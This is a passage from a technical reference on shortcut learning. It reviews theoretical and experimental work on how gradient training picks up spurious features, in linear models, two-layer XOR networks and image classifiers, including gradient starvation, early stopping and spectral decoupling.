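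The formulas are Nagarajan and colleagues' own. The table applies them to p = 0.9, and its numbers are this reference's own arithmetic.

| Time t | Core weight a | Spurious weight b | Ratio b/a | Minority score a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 5.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 12.21 |
| 5.8 billion | 21.97 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 20.87 |

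Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Nagarajan and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 in their run on this dataset. At that step size, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps, and reaching the time in the last row takes 5.8 trillion.

The spurious weight never shrinks. It rises towards half of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9, and stays there. Only its share of the weights falls, because the core weight keeps growing like ln t. The time at which b/a reaches a small value r is therefore roughly

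t ≈ (p/(1 − p))^(1/(2r)) / (2√(p(1 − p))).

For r = 0.05, this raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the tenth power. The ratio reaches 0.05 at about t = 54 when p = 0.6, but not until about t = 14 trillion when p = 0.95. This explains why the spurious share seemed to level off at a different height for each p in Nagarajan and colleagues' plots, although every curve was falling toward zero.

The minority score is positive at every t above 0, so the model always classifies all four kinds of point correctly. Flipping the correlation at test time causes no errors either, as long as the spurious feature keeps the values 1 and −1. The spurious feature causes errors only if it is larger at test time than in training. If it equals −sy, the signed score is a − sb, which is negative when s exceeds a/b. That threshold is 2.2 at t = 10, 5.8 at t = 1,000 and 12 at t = 1,000,000. A weaker core feature would also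 cause errors, but Nagarajan and colleagues' rules for easy tasks exclude that change and allow only new values of the spurious feature at test time.

Logistic loss gives nearly the same curves. The majority follows (a + b) + e^(a+b) = 1 + 2pt, and the minority follows the analogous equation. For p = 0.9, the spurious weight peaks at about 1.14 near t = 55, then settles back to 1.10. Nagarajan and colleagues' proof for this loss treats the final value as an upper bound, which the weight slightly exceeds, but the ratio still falls like 1/ln t.

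### Why the early steps matter

At t = 0, when all examples count equally, the push on the core weight is 1 and the push on the spurious weight is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.8 for p = 0.9. Majority scores then rise faster than minority scores, so each majority example loses influence sooner. At t = 1,000, the 90% of examples in the majority and the 10% in the minority push almost equally hard, and their effects on b nearly cancel. Substituting the solution into the equation for b gives

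db/dt = (2p − 1) / ((1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)),

which falls from 0.8 at the start to about two millionths at t = 1,000. The spurious weight gets halfway to its final value by t = 1.7 and 90% of the way by t = 18.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as gradient descent absorbing the correlation in its first steps, after which the gradients are too small to remove it in a reasonable time. On the four-point dataset, the later gradients don't even point towards removal, since db/dt is always positive. Their small size matters if someone corrects the data during the run. Suppose that training on p = 0.9 continues on balanced groups, with p = 0.5. Halving the spurious weight then takes 7.5 more units of time if the switch comes at t = 10, but 600 if it comes at t = 1,000 and 600,000 if it comes at t = 1,000,000. (These figures are again this reference's own.)

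The general result, their Theorem 2, covers any of their easy tasks in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. That condition excludes geometric skew, so the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature and any reliance on it comes from a statistical skew. For gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero weights, they bound the size of the spurious part of the score relative to the core part:

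Ω( ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) ≤ spurious part / core part ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t ).

The symbols Ω and O mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors once t is large. At p = 0.5, both bounds are zero. As p approaches 1, the upper bound grows without limit, but the logarithm in the lower bound's numerator never exceeds ln 2. The theorem therefore guarantees some reliance for every p above 0.5 but does not show that the reliance becomes extreme. It does become extreme in the four-point dataset, because the ratio there is close to ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 ln t). The full version of the lower bound also weakens when some training examples lie much further from the boundary than others.

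The proof works because the core features affect only how fast the spurious weight moves, not where it stops. If the spurious feature takes the values B and −B, its weight b changes at a rate equal to a positive number times p e^(−Bb) − (1 − p)e^(Bb). This rate is zero when Bb is half of ln(p/(1 − p)). The spurious feature therefore cannot contribute more than that amount to the score, however large B is, whereas the core part grows like ln t. Nagarajan and colleagues also found a statistical skew in neural networks by duplicating majority images.

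### Different speeds under squared loss

The four-point dataset has two features and no noise. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) solves a model with noisy inputs in many dimensions. The inputs come from two round clusters whose centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, along a direction called the shift. A fixed weight vector, the "teacher", labels each input by the sign of their dot product. The "student" is a linear classifier trained on squared loss by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for one step and then discards it, so memorisation plays no part.

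Jain and colleagues follow a few summary numbers instead of every weight. R measures the student's alignment with the teacher, M its alignment with the shift, and Q its squared length. Each step changes these numbers at random, but the randomness averages out as the number of input dimensions d grows. Jain and colleagues prove that the numbers then follow a fixed set of differential equations, with time t equal to the number of examples divided by d. Simulations with d = 1,000 closely match the solution of these equations.

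To model a spurious feature, they give both clusters the same size, variance and teacher, and tilt the teacher slightly towards the shift. Most inputs in one cluster then have the label +1 and most in the other have −1. The cluster acts as the background, and the teacher's direction acts as the core feature. Let S be the squared length of the shift divided by d, let Δ be the variance within each cluster, and let η set the step size. Starting from zero weights,

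M(t) = M∞ (1 − e^(−η(S+Δ)t))

R(t) = R∞ (1 − e^(−ηΔt)) + k (e^(−ηΔt) − e^(−η(S+Δ)t)),

where M∞ and R∞ are the final values and k is a constant. The spurious alignment settles over a time of 1/(η(S + Δ)), while the core alignment needs about 1/(ηΔ). In Jain and colleagues' example, S = 16, Δ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and p = 0.9, so these times are 0.12 and 20. With 1,000 input dimensions, that is about 120 examples for the background and 20,000 for the core feature. The gap arises because squared loss learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most, and the distance between the clusters makes the shift that direction.

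In the plot by Jain and colleagues, the student first points almost exactly along the shift and later almost exactly along the teacher. They conclude that the effect of the spurious correlation is transient. Their formulas support this for the student's direction but not for its predictions, because M does not fall after reaching its final value. As in the four-point dataset, the spurious share falls only because the core part grows.

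The share is also a poor guide here because the shift is long. By this reference's calculation from their formulas, the final student has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the teacher, where 1 means the same direction, yet it classifies only about 14% of new minority examples correctly. In the mostly positive cluster, its scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so only 1.4% of them are negative, although 10% of the labels are. Squared loss pulls the average score towards the average label, which is 0.8 in this cluster, and this offset outweighs the core feature for most of the minority. Average accuracy ends near 91%, barely above the 90% that the background alone would give.

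Longer training would not help. Squared loss has a finite end point, unlike logistic loss on separable data, and the student approaches it exponentially fast. Online training with a constant step size η also adds persistent random variation, so the end point depends on η. For a single cluster centred at the origin, the final error is (1 − 2/π)/(1 − ηΔ/2), which is 0.36 for very small steps and twice that when ηΔ = 1. Training diverges when ηΔ reaches 2.

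### Preferences that change during training

Jain and colleagues use the same equations to study fairness, asking which of two subpopulations the student performs better on. Each cluster is now a subpopulation with its own share of the data, its own variance and a slightly different teacher. These subpopulations differ from the majority and minority groups defined by p, since a cluster can contain examples from both groups.

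When both clusters are centred at the origin, the student first improves faster on the one with the larger variance. If the teachers are similar, the initial rates of improvement differ by roughly the ratio of the standard deviations. At the end of training, with small steps, the student favours the cluster with the larger product of data share and standard deviation, which can be the other cluster. In one example, a cluster with variance 0.1 supplies 80% of the data and a cluster with variance 1 supplies 20%. The error on the smaller cluster first falls about three times as fast. But the product is 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.25 for the larger cluster and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the smaller one, so the student ends up favouring the larger cluster.

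Much of this reversal comes from the student's length. For a single cluster of variance Δ, squared loss is lowest when Q = 2/(πΔ), which is 0.64 for a variance of 1 and 6.4 for a variance of 0.1. If Q starts near zero, it reaches 0.64 first. As Q grows further, the loss rises on the high-variance cluster and keeps falling on the low-variance one.

Moving the centres apart adds an earlier phase in which the shift dominates. In Jain and colleagues' main example, one cluster has 75% of the data, the lower variance and the more uneven labels. The student does better on this cluster at first, then on the other, and finally on this one again. Comparing an early checkpoint with the final model would miss the period when the student does better on the other cluster.

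They looked for the same pattern in real images. For handwritten digits, they trained a two-layer network to detect whether an image had been rotated, with digits 0 to 4 as one subpopulation and 5 to 9 as the other. They made one subpopulation five times as bright, which raises its variance, and gave it only 10% of the data. Over 100 runs, the network favoured the bright digits early and the common digits later. When they also made rotations more frequent in one subpopulation, the additional early phase appeared. On CIFAR-10, changing the shares of the two subpopulations made almost no difference until near the end of training, as the theory predicts.

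The evidence from CelebA is weaker. Jain and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18, trained only a new final layer, and compared accuracy between people with and without a second attribute. They show three pairs of attributes, with four runs each, for which the favoured subpopulation changed, and report no change for several other pairs. Reversals can therefore happen on real photographs, but these results do not show how common they are. The experiments also compare subpopulations without separately measuring accuracy on examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, so they support the account of changing preferences more than the claim that spurious alignment is transient.

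The final preference also depends on how the network is trained. On synthetic data, a two-layer network trained with the logistic loss showed the same three phases. When Jain and colleagues added weight decay, the network ended up favouring the high-variance cluster instead. This fits the account based on length, because weight decay keeps the weights small.

### When stopping early beats the limit

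In the four-point dataset, every additional step brings the model closer to a limit solution that ignores the background. When the labels are noisy and the model has enough parameters to fit the noise, further training eventually makes the model worse. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove this for Gaussian inputs in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. A true weight vector w* gives each input x a probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)) of the label +1, so even a perfect model would get some labels wrong. But with at least as many effective dimensions as training examples, the training data are still separable, so the limit solution is again the max-margin classifier.

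In one simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the expected loss and the error rate on new data both came close to their best possible values partway through training, then rose again as the model began to fit every training label.

Their theorems show that if training stops at the right moment, the expected loss and the error rate both approach their best possible values as the number of examples n grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training never stops, the expected loss goes to infinity for any fixed n, as in Soudry and colleagues' earlier result.

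That failure comes only from the growth of the weights. The error rate does not depend on their size, so it is a stricter test, and Wu and colleagues show that the limit can do badly on it too. For a class of problems in which w* involves few directions and the number of dimensions exceeds n by a factor roughly proportional to ln n, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, such as from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping and a w* of fixed length, their upper bound on the excess error shrinks like n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so about sixteen times as many examples halve it.

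Early stopping helps because gradient descent can reach a low training loss before its weight vector becomes long. Let u be any fixed weight vector, and suppose that training stops as soon as the model's loss is no higher than that of u. Wu and colleagues show that, one step earlier, the distance from the model's weights to u was at most the length of u, so the weights were at most twice as long as u. If training continues instead, the weights grow without bound as the model fits every noisy label. Stopping at time t, measured as steps times step size, also resembles adding a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2t) to the loss. The early-stopped and penalized weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4.

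The stopping time in these theorems depends on w*, which is unknown in practice, so the results describe training with a perfectly tuned stopping time. More importantly for shortcut learning, Wu and colleagues do not model spurious features or groups, and their test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Early stopping brings the model close to the best predictor for that distribution, and that predictor may rely on the background.

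Suppose the core feature is y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise, independently of the noise. The best predictor then gives the core feature a weight of 2 and the spurious feature a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. By this reference's calculation, it misclassifies 7% of all examples but 54% of the minority. A classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify 16% of each group. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for the expected loss extends to many non-Gaussian inputs, including these. With enough data, a run stopped at their ideal time would therefore approach the best predictor, which misclassifies more than half of the minority.

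## A two-layer network followed from its first step

A linear classifier receives the core feature as an input, but a neural network usually has to build it from several inputs. A spurious feature that is already an input therefore has an advantage from the start. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow how the two features compete during the training of a two-layer network. Unlike several earlier theorems on early learning, theirs does not replace the network with a linear approximation or change the training algorithm.

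### A label that depends on two inputs together

Each input x consists of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The pair (x₁, x₂) is the core feature because it determines every label. Neither number alone predicts the label, since both labels are equally common whatever that number's value. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random noise.

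The network has K hidden neurons. Neuron j adds up the inputs with weights wⱼ, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight vⱼ. The network's score is the average over all neurons:

f(x) = (1/K) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

Four neurons are enough to compute XOR. Two have positive output weights and respond to (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and two have negative output weights and respond to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The core part of a neuron's input weights is therefore their component along (1, −1) if the output weight is positive, and along (1, 1) if it is negative. Let c be the length of this core part and s the size of the weight on x₃.

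Training starts with input weights of length θ in random directions and output weights of θ or −θ. The length is spread over d inputs, so c and s both start near θ/√d. Online stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on twice the logistic loss, with a new batch of examples at every step. There is no fixed training set, so neither memorisation nor geometric skew can explain any reliance on x₃.

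### Why the spurious weight grows first

While the scores are near zero, all examples count about equally in the gradient. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the weight on x₃ then changes at a rate of about v(p − ½), where v is the output weight and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size η. This rate has the same sign as v. In about half of the neurons, the weight on x₃ starts with the opposite sign, so it shrinks to zero and then grows with the same sign as v. Aligning the signs takes only about √(log d / d)/η steps, because the rate is proportional to θ and the weights start close to zero.

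After that, the two layers reinforce each other. A larger output weight increases the push on s, and a larger s increases the push on the output weight. The result is exponential growth:

s(t+1) − s(t) ≈ constant × η × (s(t) + θ)

The sum s + θ grows by roughly the same factor at every step. This phase lasts about log(log d)/η steps, and log(log d) is small even when d is very large (2.6 for d = 1,000,000). By the end of the phase, s is larger than all the other parts of the neuron's input weights combined, and the predicted label equals x₃ for almost every input. The network already misclassifies nearly all minority examples, although its scores are still close to zero.

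The core part starts more slowly because of how a neuron switches on and off. For a neuron with a positive output weight, inputs with (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have the label +1, but they push the core part in opposite directions. If the neuron is active equally often on both kinds, the pushes cancel. A net push comes only from inputs on which the core part decides whether the neuron is active, and early in training the share of such inputs is roughly proportional to c. Since c starts about √d times smaller than θ, the first push on it is about √d times smaller than the push on s. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove the bound

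c(t+1) − c(t) ≤ constant × η × (c(t) + θ (log d)^C / √d),

where C is a constant. This has the same form as the equation for s, apart from a much smaller added term. Their argument does not yet need the spurious feature to suppress the core one.

With d = 100, θ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, c starts near 0.001. By this reference's calculation from their first-order formulas, c initially grows at about 0.40c, or 0.0004 per unit of time, while s grows at 0.40θ, or 0.004. Both rates have the same factor of 0.40, so s takes an early lead entirely because θ is about ten times as large as the starting value of c.

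### Slowdown and suppression

Once the scores are no longer small, examples differ in their influence. Let ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label when the signed score is u. After the exponential phase, majority examples have signed scores close to a common value γ and minority examples have scores close to −γ, where γ is proportional to the average of s² over the neurons. The spurious weight then follows

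s(t+1) − s(t) ≈ η s(t) (p − ψ(γ)).

Here ψ(γ) is the probability the network assigns to the label that agrees with x₃. It starts at one half, so s initially grows at the rate p − ½, and growth slows as ψ(γ) approaches p. When p is close to 1 and γ is large, the factor in brackets is about e^(−γ) − (1 − p).

The core part now satisfies a stricter bound:

c(t+1) − c(t) ≤ constant × η × (e^(−γ) s² c(t) + θ / (√d log d)),

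with s taken from the neuron where it is largest. At γ = 5, the factor e^(−γ) is 0.007. The majority examples already have high signed scores, so they contribute little to the gradient. A large s also decides almost alone whether a neuron is active, which leaves few inputs on which the core part makes a difference. By the end of this phase c has grown by at most a power of log d, far less than the factor of √d or more that it would need.

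Minority examples counteract this. The network misclassifies them, so they keep almost their full weight in the gradient, lowering the spurious weight and raising the core part. Only their small number limits their effect. The proof requires s to keep growing until γ reaches about log(log d), when e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. The minority share 1 − p must therefore be much smaller than 1/log d. No other step of the proof needs such a strong correlation, and the analysis of the earlier phases holds for any fixed p between one half and 1.

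### A theorem about a fixed number of steps

These phases lead to the main result, Theorem 3.2. Suppose that the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, and that the step size, the width, the initial weights and the batch size lie in suitable ranges. Then, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network reaches the following state after T steps:

- accuracy on the majority is at least 1 − d^(−C);
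- accuracy on the minority is at most d^(−C).

If θ is as small as a power of 1/d, T is of order log d/η. If θ is only as small as a power of 1/log d, T is of order log d/(η log(log d)).

The choice of T comes from *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023), which covers the same kind of network trained on XOR without a spurious feature. Glasgow proves that the expected loss comes close to zero within a constant times log d/η steps, using about d times a power of log d examples. The number of steps is logarithmic in d because the core part starts tiny but grows exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar conclude that the spurious feature dominates even with a training budget that would be enough to learn XOR alone.

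With the larger initial weights, training ends earlier in the theorem than in Glasgow's bound, by a factor of order log(log d). With the smaller weights, the number of steps has the same order, but Glasgow's guarantee assumes larger initial weights, and LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that small weights slow the learning of XOR further. The theorem therefore doesn't compare two networks with the same initial weights and the same T, one of which provably learns XOR. Their simulations, however, include a run without the spurious feature.

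The theorem also does not cover any step after T, including the limit of training. For any p below 1, a network that uses only x₃ cannot bring the expected loss to zero. At p = 0.99, its ordinary logistic loss is at least 0.056 per example, whereas a network that computes XOR can come as close to zero as its weights allow. Further training could therefore still replace the x₃ solution with the XOR solution. The theorem's condition on the minority share also fails for any fixed p once d is large enough.

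The analysis also covers only a two-layer network with one core feature, one spurious feature, and inputs of +1 and −1, for which the gradients have exact formulas. The proof requires a batch size much larger than d(log d)⁶/θ². The same phases appear under milder conditions in the simulations, where the batches contain only 5,000 examples even though d/θ² alone is a million.

### When the minority share stays fixed

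The simulations use d = 100, η = 0.05, θ = 0.01 and ten neurons. In a run with p = 0.9, the spurious weights grow quickly and then more slowly, while the core weights stay small. In runs with a large enough minority, several neurons learn the core feature around step 500, and the spurious weights rise and then fall, but not to zero.

The neurons also specialize. Those with large core parts have small spurious weights and vice versa, and there are more core neurons when the minority is larger. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already reported this kind of separation. In further runs with 50 neurons, the average signed score of the minority stays strongly negative when the minority is small. With a larger minority it becomes positive, and the network eventually classifies both the majority and the minority correctly.

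LaBonte and Muthukumar explain the delayed arrival of the core feature with a simplified model of a single neuron, their Lemma 5.1. They set the size of the output weight equal to s. A majority example then has signed score s(c + s), and a minority example has s(c − s). Let A = ψ(−s(c + s)) and B = ψ(−s(c − s)) be the weights of a majority and a minority example in the gradient. In continuous time τ, the model is

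ds/dτ = s [pA − (1 − p)B]

dc/dτ = s² c [pA + (1 − p)B].

Majority examples increase both weights, while minority examples reduce s and increase c. As long as c is negligible, s settles at √g, where g = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the equilibrium described earlier for a network without a core feature. At that point A = 1 − p and B = p, so each group pushes with a total strength of p(1 − p). The pushes cancel for s but add up for c, which grows exponentially at the rate 2p(1 − p)g. Starting from c₀, the core part overtakes the spurious weight at

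τ* = ln(√g / c₀) / (2p(1 − p)g).

The table applies this formula to c₀ = 0.01. The numbers were calculated for this reference, and the last column uses the step size from the simulations.

| p | g | Growth rate of c | Crossing time τ* | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 | 253 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,070 |

A smaller initial core part delays the crossing only logarithmically. At p = 0.9, starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the time from 12.6 to 18.5. Shrinking the minority from 10% to 0.1% has a much larger effect, multiplying the time by 32, because the total push on the core part would vanish without the misclassified minority. A network stopped at step 1,000 could have learned the core feature at p = 0.9 but hardly begun to learn it at p = 0.999, even though this model predicts that it would eventually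 learn the feature in both cases.

The lemma measures time from when s is already at its equilibrium. The spurious weight takes roughly ln(√g/s₀)/(p − ½) units of time to get there from an initial value s₀, which is 12.5 units for p = 0.9 and s₀ = 0.01. With c₀ = 0.001, the total time is about 31 units, or 620 steps. This is in the same range as the simulations in which the core feature appears around step 500, although those use other values of p.

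### What the crossing time leaves out

The lemma uses an upper bound on the growth of the core part as the actual growth and drops the small added term. It also leaves out the effect of the growing core part on the scores before the crossing. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, this last simplification shifts the crossing by an amount that does not depend on c₀.

Using a single neuron is a more serious simplification. In the simulations, the core and spurious features end up in different neurons, so a typical neuron does not go through the crossing that the lemma describes. The assumption that the output weight equals s also produces an odd result when the correlation is weak. For c₀ = 0.01, the formula gives a crossing time of 10.7 at p = 0.8, 21 at p = 0.6 and about 150 at p = 0.51. Yet at p = 0.5, x₃ is pure noise and the network learns XOR without difficulty. The lemma is therefore a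 guide only to strong correlations. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full analysis of many neurons open and suggest studying the infinite-width limit.

The lemma also casts doubt on part of their informal explanation of the simulations. They suggest that the spurious weight overshoots its equilibrium and then falls, which lets the core feature grow. In the lemma, s approaches the equilibrium from below without passing it as long as the core part is negligible, and the growing core part then pushes s down. If the simulated network behaves similarly, core learning causes the fall in the spurious weights, not the reverse.

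The lemma stops at the crossing, but the same equations suggest what happens afterwards. When both groups have large positive signed scores, A is about e^(−s(c + s)) and B is about e^(−s(c − s)). The pushes on s then cancel when the spurious feature contributes g/2 to the score, compared with g before the core feature appeared. By this reference's calculation, the network therefore keeps about half of the spurious contribution while the core contribution continues to grow. The spurious weight in the linear four-point dataset also ends at g/2, but it rises towards that value, while the network's spurious contribution falls towards it.

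### Gradient starvation during training

The suppression of the core part resembles gradient starvation, an effect that Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. When a network already classifies an example well by using one feature, the example contributes little to the gradient, so it does little to help the network learn the example's other features.

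In their model, every example of one of the two classes contains a frequent feature, and a share q of these examples also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify an example of the class. The gradient for the rare feature comes only from examples that also contain the frequent one. The weight on the frequent feature therefore grows at least 1/q times as fast as the weight on the rare feature.

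Suppose that training stops when the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the correct label for every example of the class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that its probability for an example with only the rare feature is then at most

1 / (1 + e^(−q ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

For q = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, this is 72%, although the network is 99.99% confident about examples with the frequent feature.

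This bound describes the training trajectory, because δ determines when training stops. The bound rises towards 1 very slowly as δ shrinks. At q = 0.1, it reaches 99% only when δ is about 10^(−20). A higher bound also doesn't mean that the rare feature catches up with the frequent one. In a linear version of this model, the max-margin classifier needs a weight of 1 on the frequent feature to meet the required margin on examples that contain only that feature. The same weight is enough for all the other examples, so the weight on the rare feature is zero. In this case, the limit solution leads to the same conclusion as stopping early.

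With a spurious feature and p below 1, the limit can be different because minority examples contradict the feature that the network learned first. These examples keep their weight in the gradient until the network has learned something else. The frequent-and-rare model has no such examples. There were also none in an experiment by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, who brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs. A network trained on these pictures classified new pictures with the same alteration perfectly, but reached only 43.2% accuracy on unaltered ones. Since brightness predicted every training label, the network could fit the data without learning the animals' shapes.

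### Gradient starvation at the end of training

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later gave the term a different mathematical definition. They use the same neural tangent kernel approximation as Lim and colleagues, which replaces the network with a function that is linear in its parameters. They divide the training data into perpendicular directions, which they call features. Each feature j has a strength σⱼ, and zⱼ measures the network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if raising σ₁ lowers the value of z₂ at the training optimum.

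The optimum is that of the logistic loss plus weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the parameters. To find it, Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the loss of an example with signed score u as

ln(1 + e^(−u)) = max over α of [H(α) − αu],

where α lies between 0 and 1 and H(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). The maximum occurs at α = 1/(1 + e^u), which is the example's weight in the gradient. For given values of α, the best parameters have an explicit formula. Substituting it leaves a problem with one unknown αᵢ per example, and gradient ascent on that problem gives

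dαᵢ/dt = η [ln((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) − (1/λ) Σₖ Mᵢₖ αₖ].

Mᵢₖ is the kernel between examples i and k multiplied by both labels. When it is positive, learning one example also raises the signed score of the second, which reduces the second example's weight in the gradient. This coupling is how a strong feature reduces the gradient for a weaker one.

The paper's Theorem 2 covers two features that overlap slightly, with σ₁ greater than σ₂. At the resting point of these equations, z₂ falls as σ₁² rises. The proof uses approximations that hold when the overlap is small and weight decay is weak compared with the strengths.

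The theorem describes the end point of training, although its derivation uses equations that describe change over time. These equations track the example weights under gradient ascent, whereas actual training updates the parameters by gradient descent. Pezeshki and colleagues state that the two paths need not match and that their theory relies only on the shared end point. In their illustration with two examples and two features, the plotted paths differ but end at the same values.

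This small illustration fixes σ₂ at 2 and weight decay λ at 0.1. As σ₁ rises from 2 to 4 and then 6, this reference's solution of the equations gives z₁ = 3.7, 5.3 and 6.2. The final response to the weaker feature, z₂, falls from 0.53 to 0.46 and then 0.36, a modest reduction of about a third.

This definition requires weight decay, because without it separable data have no finite optimum and so no final z₂ to compare. The theorem also does not cover the XOR network, whose neurons change substantially during training. According to Glasgow, the linearised network needs about d² examples to learn XOR, while the fully trained network needs only about d, up to powers of log d. In both LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis and that of Pezeshki and colleagues, well-classified examples stop contributing to the gradient. The first shows the effect after a set number of steps, and the second shows the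 effect on a finite optimum.

Their proposed remedy is spectral decoupling, the squared penalty on the output that Puli and colleagues later tested. It replaces the penalty on the parameters, and the equation for each example becomes

dαᵢ/dt = η [ln((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) − αᵢ/λ].

The terms that linked the examples are gone, so every αᵢ moves to the same value. All examples then have the same signed score, provided the network has enough parameters to set each score independently. This is the uniform-margin solution that Puli and colleagues wanted to reach.

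Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits coloured red or green. They pooled two training sets, in which the colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and tested on digits for which it agreed only 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so even a perfect classifier of shapes could reach only 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. However, they used the test set to choose the settings. They also waited until step 450 to switch on the penalty, around when ordinary overfitting began, so the result may depend on the trajectory as well as the new optimum.

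A variant of the penalty with four tunable settings raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%. When Puli and colleagues later also used group labels to tune the ordinary loss, the squared penalty improved on it by much less, so much of the original gap may be due to tuning.

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the networks on coloured digits with the shapes removed, leaving only the colours. The ordinary network and the one with the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both still used colour to predict the label, but the network with the penalty was much less confident. When the shapes were present, they could outweigh the colour in that network, and its accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network. As in the XOR simulations with a larger minority, the network with the penalty learned the core feature without forgetting the spurious one.

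## Controlled experiments that record features during training

No one can write a formula for how the weights of an ordinary image network change over time, so claims about how it trains have to rest on experiments. The usual method is to build a dataset with a known spurious feature and measure how much a network relies on that feature. A single measurement at the end of a run can't separate the effect of the path training takes from the effect of the solution it approaches, but some experimental designs can.

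### Copying the majority examples

Adding copies of an example increases its weight in the gradient without moving any data point. Nagarajan and colleagues used this to test whether the statistical skew they had derived for linear models also occurs in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. In this control dataset, p = 0.5 and both groups contain the same images. They then duplicated the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority examples by about ten to one.

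For a linear classifier, this design completely separates the effect of the path from that of the limit. Every image in the control set occurs with both values of the spurious feature, so reversing the sign of the spurious weight in a max-margin solution also gives a max-margin solution. That solution is unique, so its spurious weight must be zero. As noted earlier, extra copies leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, so any reliance on the spurious feature after the copying comes from the path.

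The first task used 30,000 images from the two-class digit problem described earlier. The spurious feature was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all off or all set to the same value. The control set had 60,000 examples and the skewed set 330,000, so p rose from 0.5 to 0.91. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on each set for 50 epochs.

The second task paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with its own pattern of coloured lines. The researchers made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs, each with a different pattern, so the pattern matched the class in 10% of the control examples. Adding 405,000 copies of the matching examples raised that share to 90%. The researchers trained a 20-layer ResNet for 200 epochs.

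They then tested the networks on majority and minority images separately, and varied the strength of the spurious feature. In both tasks, the network trained on the skewed set was less robust to these changes than the one trained on the control set. On CIFAR-10, even the control network was not fully robust, though its data had neither kind of skew, so Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that networks have other reasons to use a spurious feature. The copying therefore accounts only for the difference between the two networks.

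This is good evidence that group sizes matter even when the arrangement of the points stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the limit, because a network's margin problem can have many local solutions. The copies may have changed which solution training approaches, in which case the extra reliance would never disappear. The networks were tested only after training, so the results do not show whether the gap was still shrinking. Training on the skewed digits also ran longer, since with equal batch sizes, 50 epochs take 5.5 times as many steps as on the control set. In the linear theory, extra steps reduce the spurious share, so this probably narrowed the gap.

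Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a linear classifier, where the limit is easier to check. The data contain 20 features for each of 1,892 people, and the task is to distinguish lower from higher levels of obesity. They chose use of public transport as the spurious feature, and it agreed with the label for about 47% of people. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data gave this feature a share of only 0.008 of the weights and classified every test example correctly.

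To create a geometric skew, they selected 581 people for whom the feature agreed with the label and 10 for whom it did not. The feature's share in the max-margin classifier rose to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on majority test examples and 57.2% on minority ones. To create a statistical skew, they used equal numbers of distinct people in the two groups and duplicated majority examples until they made up 75% or 85% of 500 examples. The max-margin classifier did not use the feature, but under gradient descent the feature's share fell towards zero very slowly, at a rate that depended on the skew. In this dataset, either kind of skew alone was enough to make a classifier rely on the feature, but only the reliance caused by duplication would disappear with unlimited training.

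### How a spurious feature delays the core feature

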